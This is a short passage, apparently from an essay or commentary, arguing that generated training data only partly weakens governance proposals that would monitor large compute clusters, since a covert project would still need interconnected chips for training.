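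This also weakens proposals to control AI development by monitoring large clusters. One of them, Plan A, assumes that monitors can watch every cluster big enough to use published advances, and backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine the plan. A covert project could spread data generation over sites too small to attract attention, but it would still have to train a model on the text, which requires chips with fast connections between them. Generated data makes such a project harder to detect only to the extent that it reduces the compute needed for training.
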